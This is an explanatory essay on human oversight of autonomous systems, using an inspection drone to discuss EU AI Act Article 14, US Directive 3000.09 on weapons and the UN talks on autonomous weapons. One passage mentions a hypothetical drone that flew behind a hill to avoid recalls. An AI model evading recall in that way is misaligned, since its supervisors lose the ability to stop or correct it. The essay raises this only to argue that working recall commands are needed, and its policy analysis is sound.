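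A company could use the record to explain the decision to the car's owner. It might tell her that the drone estimated a 10% chance of a faulty motor and would have turned back if the estimate had been above 11.7%. It might add that the drone treated the loss from a crash as about 7.6 times the gain from finishing the inspection, and would have turned back if that ratio had been above nine. This explanation is short, faithful to the record and free of formulas, and she could dispute either the estimate or the ratio.

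The second half of that explanation goes beyond what the Court suggested. The judges mentioned variations in the personal data, which for the drone would correspond to the facts about its motor, but not variations in how the company weighs one outcome against another. A loan applicant can learn that she would have qualified with 200 euros more income without learning why the bank set its limit there.

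To satisfy the last item in Article 14, a supervisor needs a recall command that works when she wants to stop the drone, and no record can substitute for that. The drone that flew behind a hill to avoid recalls could have perfect records and still fail this requirement, as could one that had flown out of radio range with no other safeguard.

A drone with learned utilities could probably still meet much of Article 14, which doesn't require a list of utilities. Its makers could describe how it behaved in tests and the fault rates at which it turned back. They could also rerun the flight with a different motor temperature and report whether the drone's decision changed, which is the kind of information the Court had in mind. But they couldn't supply the committee's reason for the −500.

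### Human judgement over weapons

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and substantially revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government called it a flexible term because the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The government added that human judgement doesn't require manual control. A commander could therefore exercise judgement by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then selects its own targets.

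Other, more specific parts of the directive require that operators have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. Testing must also show that the weapon will complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing. Asking an operator is a form of deferral, so like the drone's deferral, it depends on the system's own estimate being right.

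The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Since 2023 a group of government experts has been tasked with drafting elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons, leaving open whether it would be binding. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block it. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but there was none by early October. The Convention's members were due to consider the group's work at a review conference in November.

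A draft the group discussed in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and linked this to limits on a weapon's targets, how long it operates and over what area. An inspector could check a mission log against such limits more easily than against a phrase like "appropriate judgement".

### How good does oversight have to be?

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively" but doesn't define the word or set a minimum performance. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks, but a supervisor with that aim can still make things worse. Suppose the drone's operator has read the instructions, understands the table, knows about automation bias and has a working recall button. The drone's design gives her everything on the article's list, but if she picks flights to recall no better than chance, she still lowers the average score.

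Technical standards and guidance may fill part of this gap. The Omnibus says the Commission should have such support ready before the rules apply, and Spain's AI agency has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. For the drone, a useful standard would require the company to plant simulated faults, count how many the operator catches and how many fault-free drones she recalls, and repeat the test whenever the motors or the software change. No single pass mark would suit every system, because an operator who helps when faults are common can do harm when they are rare.
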